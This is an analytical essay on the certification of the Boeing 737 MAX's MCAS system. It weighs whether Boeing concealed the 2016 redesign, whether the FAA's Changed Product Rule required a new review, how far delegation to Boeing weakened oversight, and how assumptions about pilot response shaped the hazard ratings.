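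The charge was about what two Boeing technical pilots had told the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which concerned pilot training and not the safety assessment. In the agreement, prosecutors acknowledged that other Boeing employees had disclosed the wider range of MCAS to different FAA staff responsible for deciding whether the aircraft met the safety rules. Boeing's admission is therefore good evidence that some of its employees misled one FAA office, but the company did not admit to hiding the redesign from the FAA as a whole, and prosecutors did not accuse it of that.

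In October 2021, prosecutors also charged Forkner. They argued that he had learned in November 2016 that MCAS had been expanded, had kept this from the Aircraft Evaluation Group, and had thereby cheated the airlines that bought the MAX. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of all four counts of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours.

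Jurors do not give reasons, so the verdict shows only that they were not convinced beyond a reasonable doubt that Forkner had schemed to defraud the airlines. The Aircraft Evaluation Group had not received accurate information, but the jurors did not have to decide that question. No jury heard the case against Boeing itself. The acquittal still weakens the concealment theory, because prosecutors had more evidence of intent against Forkner than against anyone else.

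In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor, who presided over the Boeing case, ruled that the relatives of people killed in the crashes were crime victims under federal law because the conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" them. No court came closer to finding that the deception had contributed to the deaths. But O'Connor was deciding the families' rights in the case, and he could rely on the conspiracy Boeing had already admitted. Boeing pleaded not guilty at its arraignment three months later.

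The case then shifted to Boeing's conduct after 2021. In May 2024, the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. That finding added no evidence about MCAS. Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December.

On May 29, 2025, prosecutors and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and the department asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing promised to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and safety and quality measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant rather than face a possible independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported. The department defended the deal partly by arguing that relying on a jury to convict would be risky, according to an earlier Fortune (2025) report.

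O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, after concluding that he had no legal basis for refusing. According to FlightGlobal, he wrote that the victims' lawyers were correct that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

Some of the families appealed and lost on March 31, 2026. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already released the government from it. The court also found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the 2025 agreement, and that it had no jurisdiction to decide whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complained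 that the court was now turning them away as too late after telling them in 2023 that they were too early.

The full court later declined to rehear the case (Law360, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). By September 1, 2026, a new $444.5 million fund was about to begin paying the victims' beneficiaries (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

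The dismissal did not clear Boeing, and the appeals court did not examine what the company had told the FAA. After more than five years of litigation, the main evidence against Boeing from the criminal case is still its 2021 admission. That admission deserves some weight because Boeing had good lawyers and strong reason to keep it as narrow as possible, although companies sometimes admit things in settlements to avoid a trial.

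### Whether Boeing withheld the information or the FAA failed to connect it

The evidence for deliberate concealment is strongest on pilot training. Boeing employees chose a description of MCAS to avoid extra work, and the FAA's training staff approved the manual without knowing about the redesign. The evidence is much weaker for the safety review. Nobody has produced a message from 2016 in which a Boeing employee proposes hiding MCAS's larger authority from the FAA's engineers. Boeing, however, has not published a document in which it plainly told those engineers that MCAS could now move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees based on one sensor.

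The main question is whether Boeing withheld information that the FAA's engineers needed, or gave it to people who could not see why it mattered. If Boeing withheld it, honest disclosure would probably have led to a closer review, and the disclosure duties that Congress later enacted are a sensible remedy. If the FAA already had the important facts but they were scattered, more disclosure would have helped only if someone had been responsible for putting them together.

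The second account fits the 2016 evidence better, but it doesn't excuse Boeing. The company knew more about MCAS than anyone at the FAA and was in the best position to explain why the change mattered. On the separate question of legal obligation, Boeing's defenders could point out that the FAA's rules did not clearly require it to do so.

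## The view that the rules did not require a new review

Two official inquiries criticized Boeing and the FAA but concluded that both had followed the rules for approving a changed aircraft. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they had followed the regulations, policy and guidance for deciding which standards the MAX had to meet. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General went further and wrote that the FAA and Boeing had "followed the established certification process". It blamed limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes for "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

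Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the senior Republicans on the House transportation committee and its aviation subcommittee, had taken a similar position in 2020. In a joint statement carried by the trade publication AJOT, they argued that the FAA had followed its process at the time, but that some of the assumptions behind its decisions now needed to be re-evaluated.

If this view is right, the larger MCAS could have entered service without a new review even if every engineer had followed the rules and hidden nothing.

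(One caveat is that the inspector general may not have had everything. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee wrote that senior FAA leaders "may have obstructed" an inspector general's review of the crashes. This is a tentative allegation, but it is a reason not to treat the finding about the process as the last word.)

### How the Changed Product Rule works

The FAA wrote the modern Changed Product Rule because small design changes add up. In its 1997 proposal, the FAA noted that each model in a series might differ little from the one before it, while the latest differed substantially from the original. A manufacturer could therefore keep amending an old certificate and avoid newer safety standards. The final rule, published on June 7, 2000, required manufacturers to apply the latest standards to significant design changes as far as practical, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures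 for Changed Products* (2013).

The FAA first decides whether a change is "substantial", meaning so extensive that the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. Its guidance reserves this category for cases in which most of the existing evidence of compliance no longer applies. If the change is not substantial, the FAA decides whether it is "significant". A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions used to certify the older model. These tests appear in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Addendum to Final Report* (2026), where an advisory committee quotes the existing rule and proposes clarifications.

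The manufacturer must then show that "the change and areas affected by the change" meet the applicable standards, but it does not have to reassess the rest of the aircraft. The advisory committee gives the example of a new wing on an existing airliner. The wing is the change, and the part of the fuselage that holds it is an affected area because it now carries different loads. Further along the fuselage, engineers can measure the strain during flight. If it matches the old aircraft's, they can keep the old evidence for that section.

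This works well for a wing, because a change's effects spread through the structure and engineers can measure where they stop. It is harder to apply to software, which can depend on a distant component without altering it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the rule dealt effectively with discrete changes but not with cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors (how people and machines work together).

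The panel also criticized the guidance on what counts as a substantial change for concentrating on large structural changes and leaving out changes to software or to the roles of pilots and maintenance crews. Better guidance would probably still not have classified MCAS as a substantial change, since one software function hardly makes most of an airliner's existing evidence unusable. But people who learned the rule from examples about wings and engines had little reason to think of a software revision as a major change.

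### The sensor that nobody re-examined

Boeing carried the angle-of-attack sensors over from the 737 NG. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the company had not changed the sensing system, and none of the MAX's other changes, including MCAS, affected it. Each sensor did the same job as before and was no more likely to fail. Under the rule, the sensing system was outside the area that needed a new review.

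A faulty vane could do more damage on the MAX than on the older 737 NG. The NG did not have MCAS, but on the MAX, after the 2016 redesign, a false reading could activate MCAS and push the nose down in ordinary flight. MCAS had no effect on the vane but relied on its readings, and the phrase "areas affected by the change" does not cover that reliance.

Boeing's engineers had another chance to notice this in their single and multiple failure analysis, an internal study of how failures combine across the whole aircraft. But for the angle-of-attack system, they analyzed only what they considered the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. They had already rated that combination catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS.

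However, the worst case can stay the same while a much more likely failure becomes nearly as bad. Suppose, for illustration, that each vane fails once in 100,000 flight hours and that the two fail independently. Both would then fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion flight hours, which is within the limit of once in 1 billion for a catastrophic outcome. A single vane would fail 10,000 times more often than that limit allows. If MCAS made the single failure potentially catastrophic, the aircraft no longer met the standard, even though the worst case in Boeing's analysis had not changed.

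The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended extending the test to "change, areas affected by the change, and areas affecting a change". Engineers adding MCAS would then have had to list what the function depended on and check whether each item was good enough for its new use, including whether a vane reliable enough to trigger a warning was also reliable enough for a system that moves the stabilizer.

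The panel also wanted manufacturers to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until they can show otherwise. It argued that the rule was meant to work this way, from the top down, whereas Boeing's submissions matched each change separately to particular regulations.

There is a reasonable objection about cost. Almost every function on an airliner depends on electrical power, computers and several sensors, so a list of everything that affects a change could grow until it covered most of the aircraft. The FAA would need some way to decide where to stop. (The 2026 committee proposed one, which follows the chain of components that contribute to a particular failure.)

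The remedy might also have prompted a review too early to catch the redesign. The original, weaker MCAS already used the vane, and engineers who examined the vane's new role then might reasonably have accepted it. They would have needed to examine it again in 2016, after Boeing removed the G-force condition.

### When the design changed partway through

The Changed Product Rule did not clearly prompt a new review. It compares a new version of an aircraft with one that the FAA has already approved. The FAA had approved neither the original MCAS nor the enlarged one by March 2016, so both were part of the difference between the NG and the MAX. Whether anyone reopened the safety analysis depended on the ordinary certification procedures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA consider adding "feedback paths" to those procedures, so that a design change would lead people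 to revisit the earlier analyses.

Boeing considered whether the safety assessment needed revising and decided that it did not. The panel found that Boeing based its failure analysis on Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values for MCAS. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, during flight testing, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so adding low speeds could not make matters worse.

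This argument has some basis in physics. The force from a tilted stabilizer grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so at the same altitude a 2.5-degree movement produces about as much force as a 0.6-degree movement at twice the speed. If Boeing had already accepted 0.6 degrees at high speed, 2.5 degrees at half that speed could look equivalent.

But an engineer who asked only which speed was most demanding would have missed two problems. First, the aircraft does not stay at half the speed. If the stabilizer forces the nose down and the crew cannot correct it, the aircraft dives and accelerates, and the same 2.5 degrees pushes harder as the speed rises. Second, the argument covers only how bad a failure would be, and the redesign had also made one more likely, because a false reading could now activate MCAS without a high G-force.

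Boeing's early hazard rating made a new review even less likely. Insurance Journal (2020), describing the inspector general's timeline, reported that the rating rested on an assumption and allowed the company to avoid more complex safety assessments. In the Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis*, two FAA officials recalled that an early Boeing review had not treated MCAS as risky and had not prompted extra scrutiny from the agency's engineers. In that review, Boeing described MCAS as a function that would rarely activate, and it sent no further safety assessment to the FAA engineers responsible for MCAS.

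So the first classification determined how much attention MCAS got, and that level of attention made anyone unlikely to revisit the classification. To prevent this, the Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed requiring manufacturers to point out any functional change as early as possible, whatever its preliminary hazard rating.

Boeing submitted the hazard assessment and the preliminary safety assessment to the FAA only around the type inspection authorization, when the agency clears an aircraft for official certification flight tests. The panel considered this "much too late" for the agency to influence the design of MCAS. The FAA also received only a summary of the hazard assessment, while the details and some important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal coordination sheets.

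Revising old 737 NG documents scattered the description of MCAS and also carried old conclusions over to the MAX. The panel found that Boeing had reused parts of the NG's safety assessment without examining closely enough whether they still applied.

Boeing also cited the MAX's similarity to the NG when it requested exceptions from newer rules, including the one on cockpit alerts. It argued that differences between the two models might confuse pilots. This assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the NG, but some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot.

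### Why the FAA opened no issue paper on MCAS

An issue paper could have forced somebody to consider MCAS as a whole. The FAA wrote issue papers for other parts of the project, including the methods Boeing used to catch design errors, but not for MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA should have written one, because MCAS moved the stabilizer to change the feel of the control column rather than to trim the aircraft, a new use that the regulations did not cover.

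The panel thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. This seems plausible, because an engineer writing about a new use of the stabilizer would naturally ask how far it could move, which signal controlled it and what would happen if that signal were wrong. The answers would have been alarming with the figures from 2016. The FAA must also close every issue paper before it certifies an aircraft, so an open paper on MCAS would have given the agency a reason to ask for the final figures.

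It is still a judgment about something that never happened. An early paper based on the 0.6-degree version might have been closed before the redesign. The panel also noticed inconsistent definitions and grammatical mistakes in some of the papers the FAA had closed, and suspected that the work had been rushed.

As for why nobody opened one, the panel's explanation is that information about MCAS reached separate groups in pieces, so that FAA staff could not easily see what the system implied. Boeing's engineers had their own reason for not raising it. They did not regard MCAS as new or novel, partly because a version was already flying on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. (This also suited the 2013 decision to present MCAS to outsiders as part of Speed Trim.)

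The panel rejected the comparison because the tanker's MCAS differed in important ways, both in what it did and in how it worked. The redesign made the comparison weaker in 2016 than it had been in 2013. The high-speed values in Revision C were of the kind used on the tanker, but the low-speed values were new.

The FAA had no clear way to catch a mistake like this. The panel could not work out how anyone chose which features to present to the agency's Boeing office. Other aviation authorities had published guidelines for this choice, typically based on a feature's criticality, its novelty and past experience. At the FAA, the decision depended heavily on the manufacturer. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the inspector general's finding that the agency relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes. Boeing had not identified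 MCAS as one, so the FAA did not focus on it.

### The FAA's unfinished review

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA began an internal review of its work in January 2019 and analyzed MCAS in detail for the first time, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. In the draft report that followed, FAA staff concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood MCAS from the safety assessment.

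Gates reported that the draft was still with FAA managers when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed that March. The managers never finished it and told the inspector general that they "considered it overtaken by events".

The problems Gates describes from the draft are unclear and incomplete information, not broken rules, which fits the view that the process itself was at fault. But this is weak evidence that Boeing complied, because the FAA was judging its own approval and managers never signed off on the result. The draft also suggests that compliance was a rather low bar. A safety assessment should let someone other than its author check the argument, and FAA staff had concluded that nobody could have done so from this one.

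### How much the vague wording mattered

Critics can argue that such loosely worded rules let a manufacturer choose the interpretation that suits it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had not clearly defined "substantial", "affect" or "material", although each term can determine how much of an aircraft is reviewed again. FAA officials gave the panel differing opinions on how to apply the Changed Product Rule, and some complained that the guidance was vague. The panel described certification as the product of negotiation between the manufacturer and the FAA. The industry has the same difficulty, and the advisory committee's addendum for the FAA called the boundaries of affected areas "historically one of the most contentious aspects" of the process.

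The best argument for this view is that FAA staff had "no doubt" that the MAX qualified as a derivative (a new version of an existing aircraft) and did not need a new type certificate. Boeing apparently did not have to push them toward a reading that suited the company. Their confidence was reasonable under the existing guidance, since much of the evidence for the earlier 737 NG still applied to the MAX.

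But that decision was about the whole aircraft and depended on the meaning of "substantial". Whether the vane needed a new review depended on the meaning of "affect", and the staff's confidence about derivative status is very little help with that question. MCAS did not affect the vane in the ordinary sense, but it did in a broader sense, because it changed what a faulty vane would do to the aircraft and its crew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review came close to the broader interpretation when it found that adding MCAS had, in some conditions, invalidated the old assumptions about how pilots would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading.

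There is no sign that anyone at Boeing or the FAA argued at the time about whether the rules required a new review. It seems more likely that neither organization noticed the rules were ambiguous than that Boeing exploited the ambiguity. Clearer wording would still have helped, mainly by prompting people to ask about the angle-of-attack vane.

### Whether they really followed the process

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's finding that Boeing and the FAA followed the process covers only how they chose the standards for the MAX. The review was much less satisfied with how they had applied some of those standards.

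One example is 14 CFR 25.1302, which requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely use the equipment on the flight deck. The FAA's official record of the MAX's standards listed no exception to this rule, which implied that it covered the whole aircraft. In practice, Boeing and the FAA applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to comply, and nobody designed human factors tests for it.

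Boeing had also chosen to follow ARP4754A, an industry standard for developing complex systems. The panel found many instances in which Boeing's process did not meet the standard's objectives. The panel thought Boeing should have used the standard's guidance to assess MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had also departed from its own instructions for safe design by relying on pilots to deal with MCAS failures before trying to remove the hazard or add protections and warnings.

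MCAS was itself a change, so Boeing had to show that it was safe whether or not the vane counted as affected. A proper assessment of MCAS would have included a false signal from the vane, its only angle-of-attack input. The Changed Product Rule did not require anyone to re-examine the vane as a component, but that does not excuse the failure to examine how MCAS would respond to a false reading.

The rules were therefore weak where the redesign needed a check, but they did not make a new assessment unnecessary. They depended heavily on the judgment of whoever decided whether a change was important enough to raise. Formally, the FAA determines whether a change is significant and whether an area is unaffected. For MCAS, the agency relied on Boeing's account of what had changed.

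## The view that delegation removed the regulator from the decision

Some critics focus more on who applied the certification rules than on what the rules said. Boeing proposed the MCAS redesign, and its staff judged how important the change was, which documents to revise and what to tell the FAA. By early 2017 they were also responsible for approving the safety assessments. Because one company controlled all these steps, the redesign could go unreviewed without anyone lying or breaking a rule. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure largely took this view, and concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and public safety.

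### How much the FAA handed over

At first the FAA kept most of the certification plans for itself, but it delegated more of them as the project went on. The counts for the early years differ a little, perhaps because the number of plans was still changing.

| When | Plans delegated to Boeing | Share | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 28 of 87 | 32% | House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
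| Start of the project | 35 of 93 | 38% | Special Committee |
| Start of the project | Not given | About 40% | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
| November 2016 | 79 of 91 | 87% | House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |

Four months before it certified the aircraft, the FAA was still responsible for only 12 certification plans. Delegation on this scale was not unusual. FAA data for 2018 show that four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more surprised that the FAA had let Boeing's unit accept certification plans at all, since a plan determines what evidence the manufacturer must produce and who will check it. The practice did not seem widespread, though the panel had not studied other manufacturers exhaustively.

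Staffing was just as lopsided. In 2019 the panel counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organization and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior, and the office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner programs.

These figures date from three years after the redesign, and the ratio of 33 to one exaggerates the mismatch. Boeing's unit covered every airliner the company made and included factory inspectors as well as engineers. The Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process counted 1,399 members in the unit, of whom 1,004 worked in engineering. That is still about 42 Boeing engineers for each FAA engineer, but delegation exists so that the FAA does not have to match Boeing person for person.

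A bigger problem was that the 24 engineers had to audit Boeing's unit as well as review whatever the FAA had kept. The inspector general had warned in 2015 that the FAA had no proper way to work out how many people this oversight needed, and that the FAA's findings often concerned minor matters such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before certification, three unions with members at the FAA wrote that its Boeing office "does not allocate significant resources to oversight". The inspector general had found much the same thing and, unlike the unions, did not stand to gain from more staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the shortages may have left too few FAA specialists involved in the MAX.

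### The two safety assessments

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve both safety assessments that covered MCAS, one for the stabilizer and one for the flight control computer. It delegated that authority to Boeing's unit in the winter of 2016–17, more than seven months after the redesign.

In the FAA's defense, the Special Committee says the agency delegated the flight control system, including MCAS, only after several years of design review and discussion. FAA policy supports such delegation. According to an agency order, FAA involvement is less valuable "when appropriate trust and designee capability exists", and delegating in those cases frees engineers for matters they understand less well.

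This makes sense if the design stays the same while trust builds. But the FAA had formed much of its view of MCAS before March 2016, and Boeing had not updated the plans to describe the new version. The FAA engineer who recommended the handover said he had not known about MCAS's increased authority, so his recommendation may have been sensible for the system he thought he was looking at.

The timing also poses a problem for critics of delegation. For more than seven months after the redesign, the FAA still had the power to approve both assessments, but its certification engineers did not learn what had changed. Formal control over an assessment was of little use to engineers who did not know it was out of date.

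Delegation did remove one last chance for the FAA to notice the problem. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the safety assessment that Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. An FAA engineer who had to sign it might have asked for those assumptions, and could then have asked how far the stabilizer would move while the pilot was reacting. But an overworked engineer would first have had to spot the gap in one of many long documents.

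### The representatives' divided position

Delegation was supposed to give the FAA people inside Boeing who would think like regulators. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers, some of them manufacturers' employees, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2009 Boeing adopted the current arrangement, in which the company appoints and manages the representatives itself.

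A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would. He thought that check was gone. This is one man's recollection, but the change in who appointed the representatives is not in dispute.

The new system also put managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of inquiries the specialists had to answer. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a representative with a question had to try to settle it inside Boeing's unit first. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only on technical points, and only to understand a documented FAA method of showing compliance. Afterwards the representative had to summarize the conversation for the unit. The panel thought these layers could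 prevent the free communication of concerns.

There is also considerable evidence of pressure. FAA enforcement investigations had found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead. Under a settlement that took effect on January 1, 2016, three months before the redesign, the people in the unit's top two positions had to agree not to "advocate" for Boeing.

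In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the results from a whistleblower. Its report also says that the 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger and more specific claim. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, knew of the survey and told House staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

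The FAA's Boeing office also interviewed representatives, and those interviews led to a formal finding and corrective action. In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were adequately independent.

None of this shows that anyone pressured a representative over MCAS. In the episodes the House report describes, colleagues explained concerns away and the representatives did not pursue them. That may be harder to guard against than a threat, because an engineer who has accepted a colleague's explanation sees nothing to report.

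### The question about a single sensor

The clearest example is from December 2015, when a representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor, the weakness that later contributed to both crashes. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, his colleagues largely dismissed the question, and nobody passed it to the FAA.

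No rule required him to pass it on. Boeing's guidelines would not have made that easy, because he was asking about Boeing's own design rather than an FAA method of compliance.

His colleagues were also answering about the original MCAS, which a faulty vane should not have triggered in an ordinary climb, so a reassuring answer would have been at least partly right. Less than four months later, the redesign made the question far more serious.

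The same representative recommended the problem report after the test flight of June 13, 2016. So one person working on the agency's behalf had raised concerns about both the single sensor and the repeated activation, but the agency learned of neither concern.

He was asking questions, and there is no sign that he foresaw an accident. But an FAA engineer who heard his questions might have asked how many sensors MCAS used and what happened when one was wrong, which are ordinary questions for a safety specialist.

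Other representatives did not report more definite facts. Several knew of the simulator finding that a response slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic, but did not tell the FAA, again because nothing specifically required it. Another had approved the 2013 plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of Speed Trim. In 2017 a representative failed to tell the agency that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two vanes disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. This omission is harder to excuse because the approved design required the alert to work.

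At least one representative saw that the arrangement was failing. In an email of February 25, 2016, five weeks before the redesign, the representative complained that some Boeing groups gave detailed plans for getting through testing to certification while others gave none. The result was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting (or rejecting)". The representative was also unsure which design changes were acceptable once official flight testing had begun, and so whether representatives were right to agree to them. A late redesign would face this kind of uncertainty, though the email was not about MCAS.

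### The case for delegation

The FAA still has good reasons to delegate certification work. Most of the world's aviation authorities do so, including those of Canada and the European Union. Manufacturers employ the people who know the most about new aircraft, and experts at the FAA and in industry told the Special Committee that engineers who leave a company for the regulator gradually lose touch with the latest technology. The workload is also large. Between 2013 and 2017, the FAA's certification service issued more than 4,000 approvals for modifications to existing designs and more than 10,000 for replacement parts, while monitoring the safety of the US-designed aircraft already in service.

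The Special Committee rejected the charge that delegation amounts to self-certification. It pointed out that representatives need years of experience, act independently of their employer when they work for the FAA, and can report pressure anonymously. They cannot make some decisions, such as granting exemptions from the rules or approving unproven technology. The committee judged the system "appropriate and effective", thought the FAA had properly chosen its level of involvement in the MAX, and warned that dismantling delegation could make flying less safe.

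Congress had heard this argument in 1973, when Representative Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, replied that the problems he had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from delegation itself. Congress left the system in place, and in 2012 and 2018 it told the FAA to delegate more.

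Deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, while the FAA was expanding delegation. Better technology and training contributed to the decline, so the figures do not prove that delegation made flying safer, but they make it difficult to claim that heavy delegation is dangerous in itself.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review was much more critical of the MAX's certification but agreed on this point. It wrote that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety", provided that the regulator is adequately engaged and oversees the work. In the panel's view, the FAA did neither for MCAS. It knew too little about the function and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

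The Special Committee's findings are weaker evidence about MCAS than about delegation in general. Its members described their approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and their instructions ruled out a technical evaluation of the aircraft. FAA staff were also less satisfied with delegation than the committee was. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 54 percent of respondents in the certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately, although only a quarter of employees in the wider safety organization replied.

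Keeping more decisions inside the FAA would not have guaranteed better ones. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing when their own specialists raised objections about the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

### Testing, approval and the choice of what the FAA saw

A regulator can let a manufacturer's employees do the testing, let them approve the results, and let the manufacturer choose what the regulator reviews. Much of the argument about delegation does not distinguish between these three powers.

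Delegated testing had little to do with the failure. The FAA initially kept 67 of the 129 flight test plans rather than delegating them, and its pilots flew the aircraft both with MCAS working and with it switched off. Those pilots were also the FAA staff who learned about the redesign, through work the agency did itself, but the information went no further.

Delegated approval deserves part of the blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, and an FAA engineer who had to approve the final assessments would have had a reason to ask questions. But the FAA had held that approval authority through most of 2016 without discovering the redesign, so keeping it a few months longer might have changed nothing.

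The record points mainly to Boeing's control over what the FAA saw. Boeing had not flagged MCAS as significant, had left the plans unchanged and had withheld some of its most revealing analyses. This also affected delegation, because the FAA decided what to delegate partly on the basis of what Boeing had told it. Even the Special Committee conceded that the depth of an FAA review depends in part on the applicant's "thorough disclosure and accurate categorization of changes".

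Boeing did not get this power from delegation. Every manufacturer has some of it, because a regulator learns about a new design mostly from the people who designed it. A defender of delegation could fairly argue that the FAA would have read the same outdated plans even if it had delegated nothing.

That is true, but the representatives were supposed to make up for this disadvantage. They worked where Boeing made the design decisions, and some of them knew things that the FAA's engineers needed to know. The FAA had authorized them to approve documents on its behalf but had given them no general duty to tell it what they learned. The agency could have corrected this flaw in how it delegated without taking back any approvals.

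When the FAA approved the redesigned MCAS in 2020, it dealt with both problems. HSToday reported that the agency made the compliance findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them to Boeing. It also required Boeing to submit a document showing how the proposed changes affected the speed trim system and the safe operation of the aircraft. The FAA's engineers had not received such a document in 2016.

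## The view that a full review would have accepted the design anyway

Accurate documents and closer oversight would have prevented the crashes only if someone at the FAA had objected to the design, and there is a serious argument that no one would have. Boeing's safety argument for MCAS depended on how pilots would respond to a false activation, and Boeing took its assumptions about pilots from FAA guidance. An FAA engineer who accepted that guidance could have known every detail of the redesign and still approved it.

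### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both accident investigations because the aircraft was designed and built in the United States. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing applied to the flight controls of all its models: that pilots would readily notice an unwanted stabilizer movement and counter it with the control column, that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately use trim to remove the extra force on the column, and that they would carry out any emergency procedure they had memorized.

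These assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. The one about trimming came almost word for word from a circular on flight testing, in which the FAA told manufacturers to expect "immediate action" from a pilot facing high control forces.

The four-second response time also came from FAA guidance. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees in that time, less than half of a full 2.5-degree command. (Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, counted only three seconds.)

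But about 1.1 degrees is right only if the pilot responds first with the trim switches. A pilot who feels the nose drop will naturally pull back on the column. On the 737, this normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but the KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) explains that Boeing had to disable this feature while MCAS was operating. The feature would otherwise have stopped MCAS, which was meant to work while a pilot was pulling. A pilot could therefore react in two seconds, pull hard, and still get the full 2.5 degrees of nose-down trim.

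Repeated activations were assumed to be harmless because the pilot would fully reverse each one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this assumption, too, was consistent with FAA guidance. It made little allowance for a pilot who reversed most, but not all, of each activation. If MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 2, the aircraft is half a degree further out of trim after every cycle. According to the KNKT, the stabilizer had 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel in total, and in this example it would run out during the fifth activation.

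### How the assumptions produced the hazard rating

Engineers rate a failure by what happens after the crew has responded, so they rate it as less severe if they assume the crew will respond well. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as major in the normal flight envelope, which covers ordinary airline flying, and as hazardous only in the outer part of the envelope. Both crashes began in ordinary climbs, where the major rating applied.

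That rating allowed one failure in 100,000 flight hours. It also meant Boeing did not have to do two detailed studies, a fault tree and a failure modes and effects analysis, which are required only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. The second study examines what happens when each component fails, and the KNKT thought it would have been able to identify the dependence on a single vane.

The 737's record suggests that whether a single sensor was reliable enough depended heavily on how its failure was rated. Boeing told the investigators about 25 activations of the stick shaker, most of them due to angle-of-attack failures, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or about one every 10 million hours. If the count is complete, a single sensor was easily reliable enough for a failure rated major, borderline for one rated hazardous, and about 100 times too unreliable for one rated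 catastrophic.

The KNKT also made a less favorable estimate from the MAX alone. It assumed that the fleet had flown about 500,000 hours when Lion Air flight 610 crashed. With two sensors on each aircraft, that gives one failure per million sensor-hours. This rate would not have met the hazardous standard, but an estimate based on one failure is very uncertain.

Boeing counted the 1-in-1,000 chance of the aircraft being in the outer envelope toward its target of 1 in 10 million, a step the Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned. The system could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. Oddly, this meant the hazardous rating allowed more frequent system failures than the major rating, which is for less serious effects.

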